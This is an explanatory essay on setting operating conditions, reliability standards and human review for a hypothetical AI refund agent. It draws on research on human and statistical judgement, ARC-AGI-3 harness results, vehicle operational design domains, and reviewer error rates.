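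Irrelevant text can also cause errors. Rajeev and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, found that a model was more than twice as likely to get a mathematics problem wrong when a remark about how much cats sleep was added to it. They had searched for phrases that would have this effect, so we can infer little from the result about how often ordinary chatter in a customer's message would cause errors.

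When sources conflict, a model may follow the wrong one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave models documents containing false answers to questions the models could answer correctly on their own. The models adopted the false answer more than 60% of the time, though less often when it was highly implausible. In the acoustics study, naming the correct source first in the instructions was enough to prevent this.

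Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the percentages are not current failure rates. The experiments do show that a model, like a person, can be given the relevant fact and still decide wrongly.

### How well people use context

Denning and Arquilla's main example is a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed a family. In their account, an algorithm marked the family's car as a likely suicide bomber's. The human operator doubted this but had too little time to work out why. The US Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. According to the review, people had watched the car for hours and misread what they saw.

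Psychologists have compared human and statistical judgement since long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies. Formulas were clearly better in 63 and clinicians in 8, and the rest were roughly even.

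Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but anyone can infer that the injury will probably keep him at home.

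This partly supports Denning and Arquilla, but people also see exceptions where there are none. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's prediction and could overrule it. The clinicians found too many exceptions and would usually have done better to follow the formula every time.

Gary Klein studied experts with excellent intuition, such as fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement. They compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighting and nursing often meet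 both conditions, but picking shares and making long-range political forecasts do not, however experienced or confident the expert is.

Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be expert at some parts of their job and poor at others without noticing where their expertise ends. A clerk who handles disputes but never finds out whether the customer was telling the truth has no feedback to learn from. After ten years in the job, she might be faster and more confident but no more accurate.

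Human skill can also depend on familiar patterns, and only an unusual test reveals this. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered far more of a position from a real game than a beginner did, but lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master relied on familiar arrangements, much as the classifier relied on where stars and moons appeared in its training pictures, although a chess master has also learned a great deal that does transfer.

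### People and machines in unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests people and AI systems on 135 small computer games, called environments, that they have not practised. Each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what these actions do or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game begins with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, making the private ones harder and deliberately different.

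The score is higher when a player works out the rules in fewer actions. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. An AI that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels weighted from 1 to 5, an AI that matches the human median on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

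The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten members of the public finished each game at their first attempt. The foundation revised or excluded games that fell short, so the 100% is partly a result of how it chose them. Individual players often failed. On the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution, according to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

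The foundation has published the players' moves but not their reasoning. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds reports from people who thought aloud while playing. Researchers can compare these reports with the records of language models.

AI scores on the private games rose quickly. The best score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and then 99.9% in a second harness.

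ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of play grows long, the adapter compacts it, so that the model can continue from a shortened version. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six settings for how much it reasons:

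| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness made more difference than any change in the reasoning setting. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work the game out again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent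 with it.

Astra could therefore work out the rules of nearly all these games, and much of its trouble in the Standard harness came from losing its earlier thinking. A person who plays for eight minutes doesn't forget the plan after every move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test in this respect. With maximum reasoning in that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished each level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

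ARC Prize changed both of the adapter's features at once, so the gap does not show which one accounts for most of the difference. Scores from different harnesses also cannot be used to rank models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widespread comparison, which TNW itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness.

A harness can also contain strategies that its human designers worked out for particular games, in which case a high score partly reflects the designers' work. For example, in the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to Astra's result, because the Provider Adapter's features are general ways of managing a long record.

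The games may also no longer have been unfamiliar. The foundation believes that developers' models had absorbed its two earlier tests, by accident or design. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of them, the model's reasoning used the test's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Opus 5's developers could have trained it on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, though nobody has shown that they did. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

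Even a perfect score on these games would be far from showing that an agent is ready to handle refunds. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. An agent can learn what a key does in a game by pressing it and losing a few points, but a refund agent that learned the policy by issuing refunds to see what happened would be spending the shop's money.

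### Dividing the work case by case

When dividing work between people and an AI agent, the useful comparison is between the agent's measured success on a kind of case and what a person would add. Denning and Arquilla would instead give people the tasks that require context and machines the tasks that designers can automate. But even routine refund requests require context, and the agent already settles 99% of those correctly.

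A clerk who reviews the agent's decisions can correct an error or introduce one. Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of its errors that the clerk corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the clerk wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

Human review reduces errors only if the agent's error rate, e, is greater than f/(c + f), where c is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Suppose a clerk corrects two thirds of the agent's errors but overrides 1% of its correct decisions after mistaking ordinary cases for exceptions. Review then helps only if the agent is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time.

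| Kind of request | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 119 |
| Conflicting records | 80 | 34 |
| Disputed | 80 | 28 |
| All requests | 250 | 181 |

The shop would do better still if the clerk reviewed only the conflicting and disputed requests. That would leave 152 errors a month, and she would read 1,000 files instead of 10,000. The clerk's rates, like the agent's, are invented, and a real clerk would probably not be equally good at every kind of request. The shop would have to measure her performance too, by checking afterwards which of her corrections were right. Telling her the results would also give her the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

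*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experimental studies and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people.

Even on routine requests, there can be facts that justify overriding the agent, and the clerk who knows about the slow scanner should be able to act on what she knows. She could correct the affected decisions one at a time, or the shop could add a sentence about the scanner to the agent's instructions. The agent might then settle some of the conflicting requests that now need her. Changing the instructions would create a new configuration, so the shop would have to measure the agent's success on those requests again before she stopped reading them.

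## Describing the conditions under which the system will act

Before the shop can test the agent on requests that the slow scanner affects, it has to write down which requests those are. It also has to write down which requests the agent may settle alone. Calling them "routine" isn't enough, because software can't apply that word and two clerks might interpret it differently. The first step is therefore to list the conditions under which the system may act, called its operating conditions. Vehicle engineers have done this for years, and several proposals for software agents borrow from them.

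### The operational design domain

A self-driving vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which its driving system "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE's *J3016* (2018), a standard vocabulary for driving automation. The conditions can include the weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a driverless vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

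An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work, so someone still has to test whether it does work in them. SAE's levels of driving automation have the same limitation, because a system's level depends on the role its designers intended for it and not necessarily on how well it performs.

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, arranges the conditions as a tree. The main branches are scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain, light and connectivity; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Each branch divides until the conditions are specific enough for the designer to state what is allowed. The standard is mainly for vehicles that can drive themselves only in some conditions, since one that could drive everywhere would have an unlimited operational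 design domain (ODD).

The conditions in which a system is permitted to act should be no wider than the evidence supports. According to guidance from the University of York, developers who can't show that a vehicle is safe enough within its stated conditions may need to restrict them further. The vehicle must also detect when the conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by minimising the risk itself, for example by pulling over. The limits therefore need a margin. Suppose tests show that a vehicle brakes reliably in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, but its rain sensor can read 2 mm an hour too low. The limit should then be a reading of 8 mm an hour, or less if the rain could get heavier before the vehicle finds somewhere to stop.

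An ODD is different from a test scenario, which describes a sequence of events. "In this district, in daylight, at up to 25 mph" is an ODD. "A cyclist swerves round a parked van as the vehicle approaches at 20 mph" is one of many scenarios within it. The standards group ASAM points out that the choice of ODD determines which scenarios matter. A shuttle on a city route has to cope with pedestrians and cyclists, while a system for dry, divided motorways needs more testing at high speed.

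### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at junctions or in the middle of them while other cars swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and said the next afternoon that its fleet was back on the roads, according to Mission Local (2025).

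Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car can also send a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, though Waymo has an interest in how people explain the failure. The 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate without a count of how often cars got stuck. Even so, Waymo's account shows how a description can include each condition and still miss their combined effect. A car could handle a dark light, and staff could answer a car that was unsure, but no car could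 observe from its own junction how many cars across the fleet were asking for help at once.

Some conditions during the power outage involved more than a single car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, and warns of what could happen if hundreds of cars lost contact with remote staff during an earthquake or fire. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

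During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later announced an update that would give every car more information about regional power cuts. In effect, the update adds a condition that the cars could not previously detect themselves.

The refund agent could overload its staff in the same way. In a normal month, the clerk reads the 1,000 requests that involve conflicting records or disputes. The Christmas mix would include 3,000 such requests a month. If she can read only 1,000 of them, her backlog would grow by 2,000 a month, even if the agent settled every routine request correctly. A delayed refund does less harm than a car waiting in a junction, but customers won't wait months for their money.

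### Rating how difficult the conditions are

An ODD sets out which conditions are allowed, but not how difficult they are. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, was an attempt to rate difficulty for robots, drones and other machines with no operator aboard. It describes a machine by the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of the environments it can perform them in, and its independence from people. All three are necessary. A washing machine, for example, needs no help during a wash, but its job and surroundings are too simple for it to be considered highly autonomous.

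Measures of mission complexity include the number of subtasks and the precision they require. Measures of environmental complexity include terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference. Measures of independence include the share of mission time in which a person intervenes. Averaging that share over a fleet can mislead, as San Francisco shows, because cars that rarely need help may all need it in the same hour.

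One proposed measure of environmental complexity is the solution ratio:

number of possible choices / number of correct choices

The ratio of available choices to correct ones is 1 for a robot that can safely go anywhere in an open field. It is 4 if only one of four directions avoids a ditch, and infinite if no choice is correct. A robot crossing a bridge may have a ratio of 1 whether the bridge is wide or barely wider than the robot, so the working group added a separate grade for how tight the clearance is. Refund decisions have the same problem. With two choices and one right answer, the ratio is 2 for both routine requests and disputes, although the agent is far less reliable on disputes.

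Averaging the scores can also mislead. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out a complex mission, however well it plans, so NIST recommends using the lower of its perception and planning scores. The framework was unfinished in 2007. Many of its measures had no formulas, and the group could not always decide whether a difficulty belonged to the mission or to the environment.

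ALFUS is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a source of scores. It also includes the sensible hypothesis that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do, and that a gap in any of the three areas can cause trouble.

### What to write down for a software agent

A description for a refund agent can leave out rain and terrain, but it needs fields that a vehicle's does not. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending ODDs to AI systems in general, with categories that include the application, the people involved, the system's interfaces and the assets at risk. Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, and that each intended use needs its own risk assessment. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs rather than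 aircraft in general.

More recent proposals are closer to a permission document. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes an "operational envelope" that lists an agent's permitted actions, its subject areas, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and its degree of independence. In the paper's example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or pass the case on, but may not approve a loan or execute a trade.

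The state of the data needs its own field, as a case from the same paper shows. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent on trial processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. None of the envelope's five parts covers how names appear in the data, so the bank could have filled in all five accurately without noticing the problem. For the refund agent, this field should include which records the agent receives, which courier they come from and whether they agree.

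The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) describes the surroundings more fully. It recommends a written authorisation for each deployment, so an agent that works in two workflows needs two. The authorisation lists the users, systems, kinds of data, languages and jurisdictions, and sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also sets stricter limits on irreversible actions. The shop can cancel store credit before the customer spends it, but may never recover a payment to the wrong card, so it could reasonably give the agent more freedom with credit.

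An operational design domain (ODD) should also include limits that have nothing to do with the system's ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which proposes an ODD with five kinds of condition, gives the example of a robot that can safely cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed there at certain hours.

The description should also include the length of the task, because errors add up over many steps, and the possibility of hostile input, such as a customer's message containing hidden instructions to the agent. These two bring the number of fields to seven, after the kind of request, the state of the data, tools and permissions, users and languages, and reversibility. What happened in San Francisco suggests an eighth: the number of cases waiting for a person.

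### From past cases to written limits

To fill in the fields, the shop should start with its records of past requests. A random sample will show common conditions but may miss rare ones. If something affects one request in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it. The shop should therefore also read complaints, review refunds it later corrected, and ask staff what they know about the records, since someone in the warehouse would probably mention the scanner.

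The shop then names the dimensions by comparing requests the agent got right with those it got wrong and looking for differences that could explain the errors. The courier might matter, for example, while the colour of the lamp probably doesn't.

For each dimension, the shop then sets a range and lists what it excludes. If a range ends at a number, cases on either side of that number are worth testing. Tuan and Sanyal do this with a $10,000 threshold in US banking rules. If the return window is 30 days, the shop should test requests from day 30 and day 31. Anything untested starts out excluded, and the shop should state this in the document so that nobody later mistakes a gap for permission.

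Finally, the shop checks that the software can detect each boundary while the agent is working, because the software can't enforce a boundary it can't detect. Many boundaries are easy. A program can compare an amount with a limit, read the courier's name or count the agent's steps.

Disputes are harder to identify, because the disagreement may appear only in the customer's words. The shop could use a proxy, such as whether the customer reports damage or a missing parcel. Suppose this misses 10% of the 200 disputes each month. The agent would decide 20 disputes alone and get 8 wrong. If the proxy also flagged 1% of the 9,000 routine requests, the clerk would have another 90 files to read. A stricter proxy would miss fewer disputes but give her more routine files to read.

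The shop can't exclude hostile input this way, since a competent fraudster will try to make a request look ordinary. It should assume that some attacks will pass every check. It can limit the damage by having the payment tool send money only to the card that paid for the order, up to a fixed amount. It also has to include attacks in the agent's tests. It is harder to tell whether a system can recognise unfamiliar cases that nobody thought to list.

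### Too many combinations to test

Even well-chosen conditions can combine in too many ways to test. Eight dimensions with three levels each make 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If the shop wanted 100 test cases for each, it would need 656,100, which is more than five years of requests.

Pairwise coverage is a way to choose a much smaller set. It requires only that every pair of levels from two different dimensions appears together in at least one test. Suppose the dimensions are the courier, the language and the number of items, with two levels each. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair:

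| Test | Courier | Language | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | English | One |
| 2 | Old | Spanish | Several |
| 3 | New | English | Several |
| 4 | New | Spanish | One |

Eight dimensions with three levels each form 28 pairs of dimensions, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so the tests must cover 252 combinations. Mathematicians call a set of tests that does this a covering array, and the computer scientist Charles Colbourn's published tables list one with only 13 tests.

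Using fewer tests can miss failures that depend on three conditions together. None of the four tests above combines the new courier, Spanish and several items, so an agent that fails only on that combination would pass them all. In the larger problem, there are 1,512 ways to combine three levels from different dimensions. Each test includes 56 of them, so 13 tests can include at most 728, or less than half.

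How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failure reports from conventional software. They found that 97% of the failures in medical devices required no more than two conditions, compared with 70% of those in a web server.

Language models are also harder to test because they can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent fails on some combination 10% of the time, a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Pairwise coverage also gives rare and common combinations similar weight, so the share of tests passed does not estimate the success rate in use. Pairwise testing is useful for finding unexpected failures with little effort before a larger test.

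The shop can also reduce the number of combinations by permitting fewer levels in some dimensions. If it permits only one level in four of the eight, 81 combinations remain.

### The refund agent's operating conditions

The shop's document could look like this, with limits that are as invented as the rest of the example:

| Field | The agent may act alone if | How the software checks |
|---|---|---|
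| Kind of request | The customer is returning an item and reports no damage or loss | Reason selected on the form, and a search of the message |
| State of the data | The order, payment and delivery records agree, and the parcel went by the tested courier | Comparison of the records |
| Tools and permissions | The model, harness, tools and policy text are the tested versions, and the agent cannot edit records | Version numbers and account permissions |
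| Users and languages | The customer is signed in to the account that placed the order and writes in English | Login and a language detector |
| Length of task | The agent makes no more than 12 tool calls | A counter in the harness |
| Reversibility | The refund is no more than 100 and goes to the card that paid | Limits in the payment tool |
| Hostile input | No reliable boundary exists, so the other limits must contain the damage | Attacks included in the tests |

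If the checks make no mistakes, 9,000 of the 10,000 requests in a normal month meet these conditions. A request that fails any check goes to the clerk, and the agent takes no further action on it.

When the eighth field, the clerk's queue, exceeds 100 requests (about two days' work for her), the software alerts a manager, who assigns more staff. It does not stop the agent, because that would only add routine requests to the queue.

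The conditions would also have protected the shop when it hired the second courier, whose unfamiliar logs caused 360 extra errors a month. The new courier's parcels would have failed the data check from the first day. But this would have sent 4,500 more requests a month to a clerk who normally reads 1,000, so the shop would have done better to test the agent on the new logs before the courier started.

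## Deciding how reliable the system must be

The shop has to decide what result would be good enough before it tests the agent on the new courier's logs or anything else. If a manager chooses the standard after learning that the agent gets 90% of conflicting requests right, she can easily persuade herself that 90% is what she had in mind. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, advises organisations to set their acceptance limits before they look at any test results.

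The shop also needs a separate standard for each kind of request. Lonkar writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 changes only a few characters but multiplies the amount by ten. The paper, which is purely theoretical, therefore sets separate limits on critical errors, so that a good average can't make up for them.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes automating as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit. This helps when nobody can estimate the cost of an error, but a single limit for all requests lets low error rates on easy requests offset high error rates on hard ones. With a limit of 2%, the refund agent could release its answers to all 9,800 routine and conflicting requests, of which 170 would be wrong. It could also release answers to 68 disputes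 and stay within the limit, even though about 27 of those answers would be wrong.

The standard must also define what an error is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts unacceptable processes as errors, along with wrong outcomes, so a correct refund is a failure if the agent opened another customer's records to reach it. The paper treats handing a case to a person as a success when the system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion. The shop would still need to track how often this happens, since an agent that handed every request to a person would never fail.

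### The break-even success rate

For each kind of request, let p be the agent's success rate and L the average cost of an error that nobody catches. Reviewing a decision costs c, and the reviewer misses a share m of the errors. The expected cost per request is then:

Without review: (1 − p)L

With review: c + m(1 − p)L

Unsupervised action is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the break-even success rate:

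p > 1 − c / ((1 − m)L)

Suppose a review costs $2 of the clerk's time. She used to correct two thirds of the agent's errors, but a new checklist has raised this to four fifths, so the share she misses is m = 0.2. An uncaught error costs $40 on a routine request and $60 when the records conflict. A mishandled dispute costs $1,000, because it can lead to bank fees, legal letters and the loss of a regular customer.

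| Kind of request | Required success rate | Agent's success rate | Cost per request without review | Cost per request with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 93.75% | 99% | $0.40 | $2.08 |
| Conflicting records | 95.8% | 90% | $6.00 | $3.20 |
| Disputed | 99.75% | 60% | $400.00 | $82.00 |

Only routine requests qualify to be handled without review. If the shop reviews nothing, errors cost it $88,400 a month. Reviewing every request lowers the monthly total, including the clerk's time, to $37,680, but reviewing only the conflicting and disputed requests lowers it to $22,560. A shop that compared only the first two totals would conclude that it should review everything.

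The clerk may also overturn a share f of the agent's correct decisions. If each of these mistakes also costs L, the required success rate becomes 1 − (c/L + f)/(1 − m + f). If f is 1%, the three required rates fall to 92.6%, 94.7% and 98.5%, and the agent still qualifies only on routine requests.

L is usually a guess, and it may be different for wrongly paying a refund than for wrongly refusing one. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) separates the fraud that automation approves from the legitimate payments it blocks, and treats the cost figures as assumptions to vary. The shop can likewise vary L to see how wrong its guess would have to be to change the decision. With f at zero, routine requests qualify if an error costs less than $250, and conflicting requests if it costs less than $25. Disputes qualify only below $6.25, so the shop doesn't need a precise value of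 L to see that they fail.

### When a person should take the whole case

Even with review, 8% of disputes would end in a wrong decision, because the agent gets 40% wrong and the clerk misses a fifth of those errors. The shop could instead give disputes to a specialist who never sees the agent's answer. If she costs $20 a case and is wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost per dispute is $20 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $70, compared with $82 for review.

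The cheapest way to handle disputes depends on how often the agent gets them right. Below 66%, it is the specialist alone, at $70 per dispute. Between 66% and 99.75%, it is the agent with review, which costs less than $70 in that range. Above 99.75%, it is the agent alone. Conflicting requests should stay with the reviewing clerk, because the $20 for a specialist is already more than the $3.20 total cost of review.

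Correcting a poor draft can also take longer than writing from scratch. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-physician conversations, which found that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a theoretical reason not to assume that two opinions are better than one. It considers rules for combining several forecasters' probability estimates into a yes-or-no answer. Each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The paper proves that a rule can be guaranteed never to be less accurate than the least accurate forecaster only if it always follows the same forecaster, except when that forecaster's estimate is exactly 50% or another forecaster is completely certain. A shop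 can still gain by combining the clerk's judgement with the agent's, but it needs evidence about how their errors overlap.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The clerk's 20% miss rate is optimistic compared with the results of some recent experiments. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, which puts m between 0.65 and 0.75.

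In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection led to a change, a reviewer with these rates would raise the error rate on conflicting refund requests from 10% to 14.6%.

The answer under review may also influence the reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The suggestions were simulated, so these are not miss rates for a real product, but the experiment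 supports hiding the agent's answer from the specialist who decides disputes.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a reviewer can't tell from a document alone which precedent is missing, and so has to redo the research. Similarly, the refund agent's summary of a case may look complete even if the agent never opened the warehouse log.

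AI reviewers have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on notes of medical consultations. One of the better methods listed the important facts in the consultation, checked the note for each, and flagged the note if a critical fact was missing. It caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the complete ones. A second reader can also miss errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal filing with non-existent cases that neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in its order.

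Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a survey of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This suggests a miss rate of about 0.12. Misheard words may be easier to spot than a fluent but mistaken judgement.

Reviewers can also catch more defects by checking more. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI drafts under instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). It caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking every draft this way is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts are defective (27/600). For a single lookup, the threshold is about 1.6% (3/(0.32 × 600)). The experiment used 25 defective drafts at each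 level of effort and did not test human reviewers.

For the shop, the required success rates under different miss rates would be:

| Share of errors missed | Routine | Conflicting records | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.20 | 93.75% | 95.8% | 99.75% |
| 0.56 | 88.6% | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 83.3% | 88.9% | 99.3% |

A worse reviewer lowers the standard an agent must meet to act without review. With a miss rate of 0.70, the agent's 90% on conflicting requests would qualify, even though the agent is no better than before. A request would cost $6.20 with review and $6.00 without it, so the review would no longer be worth the $2 it costs. The shop should try to improve the review before letting the agent settle these requests alone.

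### Hard limits on severe harm

Expected cost can make a rare disaster look acceptable. Suppose the agent has a tool for refunding orders in bulk, and in one routine request in a million it misuses the tool and loses the shop $500,000. This adds $0.50 to the average cost of an unsupervised request, bringing it to $0.90, which is still less than the $2.18 cost of review. But the agent handles 108,000 routine requests a year, so the shop has about a 10% chance each year of a loss that could close it.

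The average also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or come all at once. An agent that gets a random 1% of routine requests wrong costs the shop about $3,600 every month. An agent that makes no errors for 99 months and then gets every routine request wrong for a month has the same average, but costs $360,000 in that one month. A team of clerks is less likely to fail like this because its members tend to misread different things, whereas every copy of the agent uses the same model and instructions.

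A second agent may not catch the fault. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model often fail together. The shop therefore can't multiply two error rates of 1% and expect both agents to fail on only one request in 10,000.

L may leave out other harms. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop saves money and the customer bears the loss. The shop also can't rely on complaints to limit the damage from an irreversible action, because by then it is too late to correct the mistake.

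Safety regulators handle such risks by setting limits that apply whatever the benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2001, points out that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. As a guideline, it treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It generally regards risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, organisations must keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account.

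HSE also sets a limit for large accidents at major industrial sites. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The document is old, but HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

Aviation links the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives these upper limits in its guidance for large aircraft, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

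| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

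The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure as an overall limit divided among possible failures. All systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause one. Each condition is therefore allowed a hundredth of the total rate.

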